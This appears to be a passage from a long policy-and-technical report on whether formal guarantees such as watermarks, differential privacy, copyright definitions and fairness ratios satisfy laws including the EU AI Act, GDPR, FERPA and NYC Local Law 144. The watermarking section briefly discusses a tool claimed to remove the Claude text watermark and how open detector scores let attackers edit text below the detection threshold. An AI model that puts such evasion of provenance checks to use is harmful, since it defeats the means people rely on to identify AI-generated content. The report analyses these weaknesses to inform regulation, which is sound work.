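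A valid signature does not show that the record is true. A company can sign a false statement, and a camera that signs its photographs will also sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-generated picture. The absence of a record shows even less, since a screenshot of a signed picture has no record. A watermark or fingerprint can sometimes help recover a lost record, as Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) explain in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*.

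Nemecek and colleagues warn that the two layers can also contradict each other after somebody edits a file. For example, an editing program might sign a new record that leaves out the picture's AI origin, while the watermark remains in the pixels. Both checks would succeed but point to different conclusions. The Code requires detectors to show which technique a result is based on, where feasible, so a viewer might at least notice the conflict.

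### Image generators before the duty began

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 widely used image generators about a year before Article 50 applied. They prompted each for at least two pictures, one of "a PhD student" and one deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata and watermarks and read each company's documentation.

Nineteen of the 50 systems, or 38%, used a machine-readable mark, and five of those marked only some of their pictures. Twelve systems used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark; one used both. Only nine put a visible label on the deepfake. In five of these, users could remove or avoid the label, for example by paying for a subscription, so only four systems, or 8%, used a visible label that users could not remove or avoid.

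Eight of the ten companies that had built their own model marked their pictures, compared with 11 of the other 40. Many of those 40 used models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs, whose software includes a watermark, yet the mark was often missing from the final picture. Article 50 puts the duty on the provider of the finished system, which may be a small app company that rents a model from another company. That provider can rely on the model's watermark, but it must make sure that the mark works.

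The true share may have been higher, because the researchers had detectors for only two kinds of invisible watermark. A generator with an undocumented watermark would have counted as unmarked. The companies also had no duty to mark content yet, so the figures don't measure compliance. They do show how little marking companies did voluntarily, even though the technology was available.

### The Claude watermark

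Days after Article 50 took effect, Anthropic disclosed that every Claude model released after 2 August 2026 would watermark all its text, and that users could not turn this off. Nemecek and colleagues described the reaction in September. Some users said the watermark would damage computer code or secretly identify them. Others called it useless because it was easy to remove, or complained that nobody could avoid it. The press reported cancelled subscriptions, and a program advertised as removing the watermark received more than 10,000 stars on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

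Anthropic replied that readers can't perceive the watermark and that it has no practical effect on quality. It also said the watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens, contains no identifying information, and survives light editing but not a complete rewrite. Google has made similar claims about Gemini, supported by its comparison of 20 million responses.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text, and their results support the claim about quality for prose, though they used models other than Claude and Gemini. Another AI model compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 500 questions without knowing which were watermarked. It called most pairs a tie, and overall the watermarked answers won 50.1% of the time for one model and 51.5% for the other, where 50% would mean no difference.

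The watermark did worse on code, mainly because it was hard to detect. On 364 programming problems, the detector's AUROC was 0.55 and 0.57 for the two models, compared with 0.78 and 0.82 for prose. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. Code is often predictable, and most of these programs were short.

Nemecek and colleagues treat this as a failure to deliver the detectability that providers owe. But the European Commission reads the marking duty as excluding source code, both in the guidelines and in its answers to common questions. On that reading, the law did not require the watermark in code that users complained about.

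### Claims that outsiders can't check

Outsiders can check one of Anthropic's assurances directly by looking for hidden characters and counting tokens, and those checks supported it. The table lists other assurances that, according to Nemecek and colleagues, nobody outside the company can confirm or refute for the deployed system.

| Claim or unknown | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The watermark does not reduce quality | Matching answers from the deployed model with and without it |
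| The watermark survives light editing | Editing tests on the deployed detector, with scores as well as verdicts |
| How often the detector flags human text that the model only edited | The same access to the detector |
| How many people it wrongly flags at full scale | Published error rates and settings |
| It works equally well in different languages | Separate results for each language |
| It contains no identifying information | An independent audit of the secret keys |

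The last claim is the hardest to settle. The published method hides no message in the text, but a company that gave each customer a different key could identify the source of a text by checking which key matched. Outsiders couldn't tell from the text whether a company had done this. Releasing more text therefore wouldn't help Anthropic prove its denial or its critics prove their suspicion, and no accredited body exists to inspect the keys.

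Most of the other evidence would be easy for the companies to provide. Nemecek and colleagues say that a company can generate matching answers by changing one setting, and that existing detectors already calculate a score before converting it to a verdict. But if anyone could see the score, an attacker could keep editing a text until it fell below the threshold. The Code states that uncontrolled access to a detector can compromise the watermark. Giving access only to accredited researchers would reduce that risk and still allow independent tests.

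When Nemecek and colleagues wrote, no public tool could test the deployed text watermarks, and the public detector that Anthropic had announced was still only planned. Anthropic would set the detector's threshold, decide who could use it and handle disputes, so anyone whose own writing it wrongly attributed to Claude would have to challenge the result with Anthropic.

Providers have had their own doubts about watermarking. OpenAI built a text watermark but explained in 2024 why it had not released it. Its concerns included how many people even a low error rate would wrongly flag and how a watermark would affect non-native speakers who rely on AI to help them write. OpenAI has since signed the Code, which requires providers to watermark longer texts.

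### "As far as this is technically feasible"

A provider can answer many of these criticisms by pointing out that the law requires only what is feasible. The impossibility theorem supports this answer, because if no watermark can survive every capable attacker without making the content worse, Article 50 can't sensibly require one that does. Delbianco and colleagues add that the provision requires an adequate system and does not establish that a detector must give a definite verdict on every text.

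The feasibility defence is limited because it applies only to the four qualities, and not to the preceding sentence, which requires providers to make their output detectable. If a detector almost always misses a company's texts, a regulator could reasonably say that the company has not met that duty. The standard also rises as the technology improves. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, so a watermark that is good enough in 2026 may not be in 2028. The defence also does not excuse a company for withholding its error rates, because publishing them is already feasible.

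Even a weak watermark serves part of the marking rule's public purpose, because it helps people identify AI-generated content whose source nobody tried to hide. The rule would be most useful for catching people who set out to deceive, but it works least well against them because they can remove the mark or choose a model without one.

Suppose a provider watermarks every text longer than 200 tokens, documents its tests, and gives fact-checkers a detector. The detector finds 39% of the 200-token passages, the rate that Nemecek and colleagues measured for prose. If nobody can do much better at a reasonable cost, the provider may well comply with Article 50. A fact-checker would still miss 61% of those passages, and a member of the public without the detector could not identify any.

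## Has any technique been proved to meet a legal standard?

The proofs about unlearning, robustness and watermarks start from a technical property, and someone then has to argue that the property is close enough to what the law requires. A few researchers instead turn a phrase from a legal text into a mathematical definition and prove whether a technique satisfies it. Nissim (2021), in *Privacy*, calls the results "legal theorems". The most developed one concerns anonymous data, which the GDPR does not regulate. A company can keep, sell or publish anonymous data without worrying about erasure requests, so a proof of anonymity would be useful to it.

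### Isolating someone by luck

The GDPR's preamble requires anyone deciding whether a person is identifiable to consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". The regulation does not define singling out, but the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, described it in 2014 as isolating an individual's records in a dataset. One of its examples was a set of phone-location records without names, in which four locations were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million people.

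On the most natural reading of the GDPR's term "singling out", someone singles out Alice by giving a description that fits only her record in the dataset. *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2020) calls this "isolation" and shows that no release can prevent it.

Take a dataset of 365 random people, and assume that all birthdays are equally likely. Someone who has never seen the data guesses that exactly one person in it was born on 15 March. The probability that the guess is right is

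365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%.

The figure is about the same for any large dataset of n people and any attribute that one person in n has. With three independent guesses, the chance of isolating somebody at least once is 75%. The guesser uses no information from the company that holds the data, so even a company that published a blank page would break a law requiring it to prevent isolation.

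### Predicate singling out

Cohen and Nissim's solution is to take account of how rare the description is. They call a description a predicate, meaning a condition that each record either meets or does not. Its weight, w, is the share of the population that meets it. The chance that a blind guess isolates someone in a dataset of n people is

n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1).

The chance that a blind guess isolates someone is highest, at about 37%, when w is 1/n, and it falls towards zero for rarer descriptions. Suppose one person in a billion was born on 15 March, is vegan, speaks Dutch and plays the piano professionally. A blind guess using that description would isolate someone in a dataset of 365 people about 4 times in 10 million. If an attacker who has seen a company's release succeeds 10% of the time with equally rare descriptions, the release must have helped.

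A method prevents predicate singling out if every attacker who sees its output has at most a negligible chance of isolating someone using a description of negligible weight. A quantity is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every higher power of 1/n as the dataset size n grows.

A company could publish somebody's complete record one time in five and still comply with a simpler rule that only capped attackers' success rate at 37%.

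The definition is deliberately easy to satisfy. It assumes that the records are independent random draws from a population, and that the attacker knows nothing about the people in the dataset except what the release contains. Real attackers often know more. Cohen and Nissim argue that a method said to anonymise any data against anyone must at least work in this easier case.

### k-anonymity fails and differential privacy passes

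A table is k-anonymous if every row is identical to at least k − 1 others. To achieve this, software deletes or blurs details, for example by changing an age of 33 to "30–39". The Working Party concluded that nobody could then single out a person within a group of k.

Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation*, show how an attacker could do it with a table of medical appointments. The table gives a range of dates for each of 30 visits to a doctor, and each group contains ten patients. All ten patients in one group had their first visit on 1 January 2017, their second between 1 and 10 February, and so on through all 30 visits. Hardly anyone else in the population fits that description. The attacker adds a detail that about one patient in ten should have, such as a second visit on 1 February. The chance that exactly one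 of the ten fits is

10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9 ≈ 39%,

and for larger groups it approaches 37%. This is the birthday guess again, but now the attacker isolates someone with a description so specific that a blind guess would almost never succeed. Cohen and Nissim prove that the attack works on typical k-anonymity software, which keeps as much detail as it can to make the table useful. Nissim reports that later attacks succeed almost every time.

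Differential privacy does prevent predicate singling out. A differentially private result depends so little on any one record that an attacker can't use it to find a description that fits the dataset much better than it fits the population. If almost nobody in the population meets a description, then almost certainly nobody in the dataset does either. The chance of isolating someone is at most

n × (e^ε × w + δ).

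With 1,000 people, ε = 1, δ = 0 and a description that fits one person in a trillion, this is about 3 in a billion.

Some methods prevent predicate singling out without differential privacy. One is to publish a single exact count, such as the number of people born on 15 March. But publishing several exact counts may not prevent it. Suppose the first count is 1, and the company then publishes how many people born on 15 March are women, how many smoke and how many have diabetes. Each answer is 0 or 1, and together they reveal one person's record. A regulator who approved each count separately would have allowed the company to publish that whole record.

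### From a theorem to a legal conclusion

Nissim states the legal result as a theorem and a corollary: k-anonymity fails to prevent singling out as the GDPR requires, and therefore does not meet the GDPR's standard for anonymisation. The argument has three premises:

1. Data is anonymous only if it does not allow singling out.
2. A method that prevents singling out in the GDPR's sense must also prevent predicate singling out.
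3. Typical k-anonymity methods do not prevent predicate singling out.

Only the third is mathematics. The other two interpret the law.

The argument can show that a method fails the legal standard, but not that one meets it. Preventing predicate singling out is necessary for anonymity, so a method that doesn't prevent it fails the standard. A method that does might still let people link records or infer private facts. Altman and colleagues point out that differential privacy passes even with ε = 50, which gives almost no protection. In the example above, the limit on the attacker's chance of success would then be in the trillions, and a limit above 1 rules out nothing. The method still passes because the definition concerns what happens as datasets grow. With ε fixed, the weight w eventually becomes small enough to outweigh e^50, but a company's dataset has a fixed size, which may be too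 small for that to happen.

The Working Party reached the opposite conclusion. It found that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out, but said only that differential privacy "may not" leave such a risk. Altman and colleagues consider three ways to resolve the conflict. The regulators could be right by definition, in which case the mathematics has to change. They could be right about ordinary cases, with the attacks as exceptions. Or they could be mistaken. Altman and colleagues believe the regulators are mistaken, because the attacks work on a large class of methods and the opinion was never binding.

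Nissim adds that it should be possible to refute mathematically a claim that a technology meets a legal standard. If "preventing singling out" means whatever k-anonymity does, no attack could show that k-anonymity fails the standard. This is a good reason not to treat the 2014 opinion as final, but it doesn't establish that predicate singling out is the right replacement. Nissim accepts that other definitions could be drawn from the same text.

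The first premise can also be disputed. Altman and colleagues cite scholars who read the preamble to mean that singling out matters only when somebody is reasonably likely to use it to identify the person. On that reading, isolating a nameless row may be harmless. The EU's Court of Justice has since held that the likelihood of identification need only be insignificant, not zero, and that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. A general theorem about k-anonymity therefore can't settle whether a particular table is anonymous when a particular hospital holds it. Altman and colleagues accept that experts working with suitable data might use k-anonymity safely, but say that this needs an argument based on the facts. The theorem supports the narrower conclusion that a company can't establish anonymity merely by saying that its table is k-anonymous.

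### An empty release and a full copy

People who disagree about how to read a privacy law can still agree on some cases. In *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations*, Cohen, Altman and colleagues (2024) propose that any rule about anonymous releases should allow an empty release, such as the output of a program that always prints "0", because it does not depend on anyone's data, and should forbid a full copy of the data, which protects nobody. They also expect a rule to allow at least some informative releases and to remain protective when someone combines several releases.

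| Rule | Allows an empty release | Forbids a full copy | Allows something informative | Protects when releases are combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can isolate a record | No | Yes | No | Only because it allows nothing |
| Nobody can learn anything new about a person | Yes | Yes | No | Only because no release is informative |
| k-anonymity | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| No predicate singling out | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
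| Differential privacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but ε grows |

The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed the second rule as a goal in 1977. It would prohibit a study showing that smoking causes cancer, since anyone who reads the study learns something new about every smoker they know.

Nissim, who helped write this comparison, is one of the four inventors of differential privacy. The full comparison uses some of the principles on which differential privacy was built, such as asking how the results would differ without a given person, so differential privacy's perfect score is not surprising. But the two test cases don't depend on those principles, and they show the flaw in the literal reading of "singling out" without difficult mathematics.

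### A strict model of a student privacy law

To show that a technique complies with a law, a researcher needs a definition at least as strict as the law, so that anything that satisfies the definition also satisfies the law. Nissim, Bembenek and colleagues tried this for the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which protects student records in the United States, in *Bridging the Gap between Computer Science and Legal Approaches to Privacy* (2018).

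FERPA suits this approach because, as Cohen and Nissim note, the law and its accompanying documents describe the attacker and the attacker's goals in some detail. The regulations refer to a reasonable person in the school community who has no personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances. The 2018 study turned this description into a game of the kind used in cryptography, in which an attacker sees the result of an analysis and tries to work out private information about a student. The analysis is secure if seeing a result that used the student's data gives the attacker little advantage. Where the law was unclear, the study used the stricter reading, for example by allowing the attacker more background knowledge than the regulations suggest. It proved that differentially private analyses meet this definition, and so satisfy a wide range of interpretations of FERPA.

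This is the closest anyone has come to a proof of compliance in data protection. Lawyers can still dispute whether the model is at least as strict as the law on every point, but that claim is easier to defend than a claim that the model matches the law exactly. More importantly, the study did not say what ε should be.

Imagine a school that publishes a list showing whether each pupil passed an exam. The names on the list are already public, and the school enters "passed" for anyone without a recorded result. Before publishing, a program reverses each result with probability 1/(1 + e^ε). This method is differentially private for any ε. At ε = 50, the program reverses each result with a probability of about 2 in 10²², so the published list is almost certainly an exact copy of the results. Nobody would say that it complies with FERPA. "Differential privacy satisfies FERPA" can be true only if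 ε is small enough, and someone has to decide how small.

### Who sets ε?

Regulators have said little about what ε should be. In its 2014 opinion, the Working Party listed adding too little noise as a common mistake, which implies that some values of ε are too large, but it did not say which.

Altman and colleagues suggest wording for a regulation. A release would be acceptable if, for every combination of characteristics, either it does not cause a large relative increase in the chance of isolating someone, or both the combination and successful isolation are very rare. They recommend that policymakers set the limit for a "large" increase between 5% and 20%, and for "rare" between 0.1% and 1%.

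Differential privacy lets the chance of isolation rise by a factor of about e^ε. A company that relied on it to keep the increase below 20% would need an ε of about 0.18, or about 0.05 to keep it below 5%. Values this small can make results useless. For example, a headmaster might want to know how many pupils qualify for an advanced physics class, when the true number is 28. The standard method adds random noise to the count. With ε = 0.5, the published number is within about 6 of the true number 95% of the time, which is good enough for planning a class. With ε = 0.18 the margin is about 17, and with ε = 0.05 it is about 60, more than twice the number of qualified pupils.

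The margins would matter much less in a count of a million people, because the noise does not grow with the size of the count. A single legal limit on ε would therefore reduce the relative accuracy of a village school's counts far more than that of a national survey's. The law would also have to specify whether the limit applies to each question, each year or the lifetime of the data, because the guarantee weakens with repeated use. If the headmaster asks two questions with ε = 0.5 each, the guarantee for both together is only ε = 1.

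Altman and colleagues treat the thresholds as policy choices about how much privacy to give up for accuracy. Mathematicians can calculate how each choice affects privacy and accuracy, but they have no special authority to decide between them.

### The EDPB compares results with and without a person

The Working Party's 2014 opinion had the same problem as Dalenius's rule, because it defined inference so broadly that the smoking study would fail its test. Cohen and colleagues recommended asking instead what a release reveals about people that it would not have revealed without their data.

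The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) take a similar approach. The board adopted them as a draft for consultation on 7 July 2026, so the final wording may differ. They set three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of attributes that relates to one individual.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can connect a record to other information about the same individual.
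- **No Inference:** nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion that is both specific and meaningful. It must be about an identifiable person, be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and depend on more than general knowledge.

An organisation can test whether a conclusion about John Smith depends on his data by producing the release twice, once with his records and once without them. A conclusion that follows equally well from both releases comes from facts about the population, but if it follows only from the release that used his records, that release relates to John Smith.

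In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loan data that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay, then infers that a new applicant with those characteristics has a high risk of default. The applicant was never in the dataset, so the old loan data could still be anonymous, even though the inference could harm the applicant.

Differential privacy makes the same comparison, but the two tests differ. The EDPB asks about a particular conclusion drawn from a particular dataset, and only if that conclusion could matter to the person. Differential privacy covers every possible dataset, person and outcome, including trivial outcomes. It also compares probabilities, which matters when a method adds random noise. Two noisy releases will usually differ even if John Smith's data had no effect, so comparing one release made with his data and one made without it may not show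 whether his data had an effect. The EDPB sets no numerical limit. In a footnote, it asks whether the release would lead to a "significantly different" belief about the person, which leaves open how large a difference is acceptable, just as differential privacy does until someone chooses ε.

The comparison is only one of three options, and the EDPB prefers tracing how someone reached the conclusion. If the original data no longer exists, an organisation can instead try to show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge.

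The draft applies to AI models too, since people can prompt a model for information about a particular person. A developer could in principle train a second model without Alice's data and compare the answers, but it could not do this for millions of people. A proof of differential privacy covers all of them, so it could be useful evidence under the No Inference criterion if the developer can justify ε and each person's data appears only in the records the proof counts as theirs. If Bob's messages contain Alice's phone number, for example, removing Alice's records would leave her number in the training data.

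The criteria also have a different legal role from predicate singling out. Passing all three is sufficient for anonymity but not necessary, since data that passes "can be safely considered anonymous" and data that fails one needs further analysis. A proof that some technique always meets the three criteria would be a much stronger legal theorem than Nissim's, at least while regulators and courts accepted the criteria.

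The draft makes Nissim's corollary harder to state in general terms because it separates an isolated record from a singled-out person. If a record is unique, the organisation must still check whether anyone could use it to distinguish the individual in practice. The EDPB says that people can generally test for isolated records by looking at the released data alone. A k-anonymous table has no unique rows, so it would normally pass that criterion. Altman and colleagues warn against this kind of test because a company could pass it by printing every record twice. The EDPB prevents this by treating all the values known to concern one person as a single record, and a k-anonymous table could still fail the other two criteria because of what it reveals.

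### Copyright and near access-freeness

Copyright law has inspired similar theorems. A person who independently writes the same sentence as a novelist has not copied it, so courts ask whether the person had access to the novel. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), Vyas, Kakade and Barak apply this idea to AI. For each copyrighted work C, they imagine a "safe" model trained without C. The real model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt, every work C and every set E of possible answers,

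P(real model's answer is in E) ≤ 2^k × P(safe model's answer is in E).

If the safe model would produce a page of the novel with probability one in a trillion, and k is 1, the real model produces it with probability at most two in a trillion.

They also show how to build such a model. The developer splits the training data in two, with each work in only one half, and trains a model on each half, so for any work, one of the two models was trained without it. The developer then combines the models so that an answer is likely only if both give it a high probability. The value of k depends on how much the two models' probabilities overlap. If they overlap by half, k is 1.

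Aloni Cohen argues in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that a near access-free model can still let a user copy a work word for word. One reason is that the definition limits each answer separately. Suppose a novel is stored as a string of zeros and ones, and the user asks for one digit at a time. A safe model can only guess, so it is right half the time. A model that always gives the correct digit is only twice as likely to be right, so it satisfies the definition with k = 1. The user can then get the whole novel by asking for every digit.

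Cohen's alternative definition borrows from the software industry, where engineers avoid copying a rival's program by working in a "clean room" without access to it. The definition covers everything a user does with the model. It requires that if the user would be very unlikely to copy a work using a model that wasn't trained on it, the user must also be unlikely to copy it using the real model. A user who pastes a chapter into the prompt and asks for it back would copy it in the clean room too, so the definition offers that user no protection.

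Cohen proves that differential privacy provides this protection if each copyrighted work affects only one item in the training data. If a user's chance of copying a given work in the clean room is β, their chance of copying it with the real model is at most e^ε × β + δ. With β at one in a million, ε = 1 and δ = 0, that is less than three in a million. But famous novels appear online in many reviews, quotations and pirated copies, so a developer would have to find and remove the duplicates before relying on the theorem.

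Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023). Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, and it permits some copying, for example in a parody or a review. A model could depend heavily on a book without infringing its copyright, so a rule that limited this dependence would prohibit uses the law deliberately allows. The clean-room definition partly avoids the problem because it limits copying rather than influence, but someone still has to decide which outputs count as copies, which courts do case by case.

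## When is an inexact formal measure good enough?

No theorem about erasure, safety, watermarks or copying exactly matches the legal requirement it is meant to meet, but an inexact match may be good enough. Lawmakers often regulate something measurable in place of what they care about. A speed limit is a substitute for safe driving. Someone can drive dangerously below the limit in fog, or safely above it on an empty road, but most people would still prefer the limit to a rule that only requires safe driving.

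### The case for stand-ins

A speed limit is an inexact stand-in for safe driving, but it tells drivers in advance how fast they may go, and the police can enforce it with a camera. The AI Act uses a similar stand-in for general-purpose models. Its strictest duties for them apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, explain that proxies such as benchmark results and training computation can establish this status. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A smaller model could still be more dangerous than a larger one, so the Act lets a provider argue that its model is an exception and lets the Commission add models below the threshold.

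Many duties also require less than perfection. Article 50 requires marking only as far as is technically feasible, and CNIL accepts cost as a reason to refuse some erasure requests. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Suppose some of the X-rays used to train a tuberculosis classifier have the wrong labels. On Marino and colleagues' reading, the developer could use approximate unlearning to reduce their influence without proving that nothing remains, because the aim is accuracy, not privacy. The same method could be inadequate for Alice's erasure request. The developer might not have to find every wrong label, but some studies have found that removing only part of the bad data can make a model worse, so the developer would have to measure the accuracy afterwards.

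A narrow claim is also easier to refute. Nobody can disprove "we respect your privacy", but an auditor can disprove a company's claim that ε = 1 by showing that ε is at least 50.

### The case against

People judged by a measure tend to work towards it. If hospitals bought classifiers based on certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, developers would have a reason to train for that radius even if the classifiers then missed more patients. A certificate can also make people neglect other precautions, which is the false security that Cullen and colleagues worry about.

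Another problem is who chooses the threshold. A speed limit is imperfect, but an elected government sets it, and the drivers it restricts can vote. When a company sets its watermark detector to flag 1% of human texts, the people it wrongly flags, such as a student who wrote her own essay, have no say in that rate, and the company has little reason to choose one that suits them.

Fairness in hiring is a good test of both sides, because regulators have used a numerical measure there since the 1970s.

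### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four US agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The guidelines include a rule of thumb, found in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), for comparing groups' selection rates. If a group's rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact", meaning that the procedure disadvantages that group.

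Suppose an AI tool screens applicants and selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women for interview. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so the tool fails the test. If it had selected 48 women, the ratio would have been 0.80 and the tool would have passed.

The verdict depends on details that have little to do with fairness:

- If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6. One more woman would raise it to 0.8.
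- If a tool selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes. Yet chance alone would almost never produce such a gap in groups this large. The guidelines allow for this by saying that a smaller difference can still count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.
- If a test passes 90% of men and 75% of women, the ratio is 0.83. But the test rejects 25% of women and only 10% of men, so women fail two and a half times as often.

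Even a clear pass does not settle a discrimination claim. Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment, prohibits intentional discrimination whatever the ratio is. It also allows claims of "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out three steps for these claims. First, the applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact. The ratio is relevant mainly to the first step.

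The stage of hiring that the ratio describes also matters. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that this final result was no defence against a claim by people the exam had excluded, because Title VII protects individuals. An employer that calculates the ratio only for final hires could therefore miss a problem with its screening software.

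### Does the ratio become a target?

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the US government on the law, concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional. Part of its argument is that if unequal results can make an employer liable, the employer may work towards the measure by choosing people by race to even out the results. The opinion's main example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. In 2009 the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was itself discrimination.

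Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, defends the older approach in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. An AI tool can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain, so nobody may ever find evidence of intent to discriminate.

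In principle, the three steps answer much of the objection, because an employer with a good exam can keep it despite a low ratio. But proving that an exam is good takes work. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 essential items of documentation for one type of study that the guidelines accept. If explaining a low ratio is too much work, some employers will adjust the ratio instead. That is a reason to make the explanation easier, but not a reason for regulators to stop looking at ratios.

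The opinion does not have the force of law, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes, so employers can still be liable for disparate impact. The government is acting on it anyway. Its personnel office, OPM, has removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

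### New York's published ratios

New York City made the ratio part of a legal duty. Under Local Law 144 of 2021, an employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also notify candidates and publish a summary of the audit, including its data sources and the ratios for different groups, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) describes. The audit must cover sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

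Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision and lets employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. Outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are ignoring the law. Employers with poor ratios have the strongest reason to decide that they are exempt, so the published ratios may look better than those of employers overall.

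The city did not do much better at telling them apart. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". The Comptroller found 17 potential violations among 32 companies where the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to the Comptroller's statement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

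Even when employers publish the ratio, it is a limited measure. An auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants would have been good at the job. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) accepts this reason for choosing it but warns that equal ratios do not guarantee fairness. Suppose half of 100 men and half of 100 women are qualified. A tool selects 40 qualified men, then picks 40 women at random, of whom about 20 are qualified. The ratio is a perfect 1.0, but a qualified man had an 80% chance of selection and a qualified woman had a 40% chance.

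For tools that give each applicant a score, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows that this comparison can underestimate bias because it ignores how the scores are spread. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 scores all belong to men. The ratio of the two shares is 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will not interview any women.

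These problems are a reason to improve the measure. Filippi and colleagues could criticise it in such precise terms because the city had written it down. The rules leave other choices open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors largely decide how to get access to the tool, what further evidence to collect and how to interpret that evidence.

### Can one metric represent EU non-discrimination law?

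*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, 2021) argues that no single metric can represent EU non-discrimination law. A court has to decide which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how large a gap matters and whether the gap is justified. The EU's Court of Justice has not given these questions fixed answers. It has described the necessary gap in phrases such as "considerably smaller" and has sometimes relied on common sense without statistics. The paper describes this flexibility as a deliberate part of the law, which lets judges respond to the facts and to changes in society.

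One case they discuss concerned a British rule that allowed only people with two years in a job to claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89, which comfortably passes the American rule. In 1999 the Court of Justice said that the gap did not look considerable, but that a smaller gap could count if it persisted for a long time. The British judges then found that the gap had persisted long enough to count, but that the government had justified the rule. A program that checked one number in one year could not have reproduced this reasoning.

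Developers need something to test before their software is used, because it may assess thousands of people before anyone sues. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell largely agree. They point out that discrimination by software can be too subtle to notice without statistics, and they propose a standard measure, conditional demographic disparity, as a starting point for courts and companies. It shows whether a group makes up a larger share of rejected applicants than of accepted ones, once applicants are separated by some legitimate factor.

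Suppose a company fills two kinds of job:

| Job | Men accepted | Women accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Designer | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| Both | 42% | 18% |

The overall ratio is 0.43, but within each job men and women have the same chance, so the conditional measure shows no disparity. If applicants freely chose which job to apply for, the conditional measure may be the fairer one. If the company's advertisements steered women towards the design jobs, the conditional measure hides the effect of that steering. Someone has to make a legal judgment about whether the choice of job is a legitimate factor, because the metric doesn't determine that.

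Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues compared fairness metrics with the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) and found that both often leave their moral assumptions unstated. A court's flexible reasoning can therefore hide a questionable choice as easily as a formula can, and the formula at least gives critics something definite to challenge. This supports using metrics as evidence in court, but not letting a metric decide the case.

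### How inspections and fines affect unlearning

New York's experience suggests that even a clear duty achieves little if nobody checks. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, analyse this problem for machine unlearning with a model from game theory. A company receives deletion requests and chooses the ε of its certified removal. A smaller ε removes more of the data's influence but makes the AI model less accurate. A regulator chooses the number of inspections, m. Each inspection is a statistical test that misses the remaining influence with a probability of about e^(−ε), so the chance that at least one inspection detects it is

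1 − e^(−mε).

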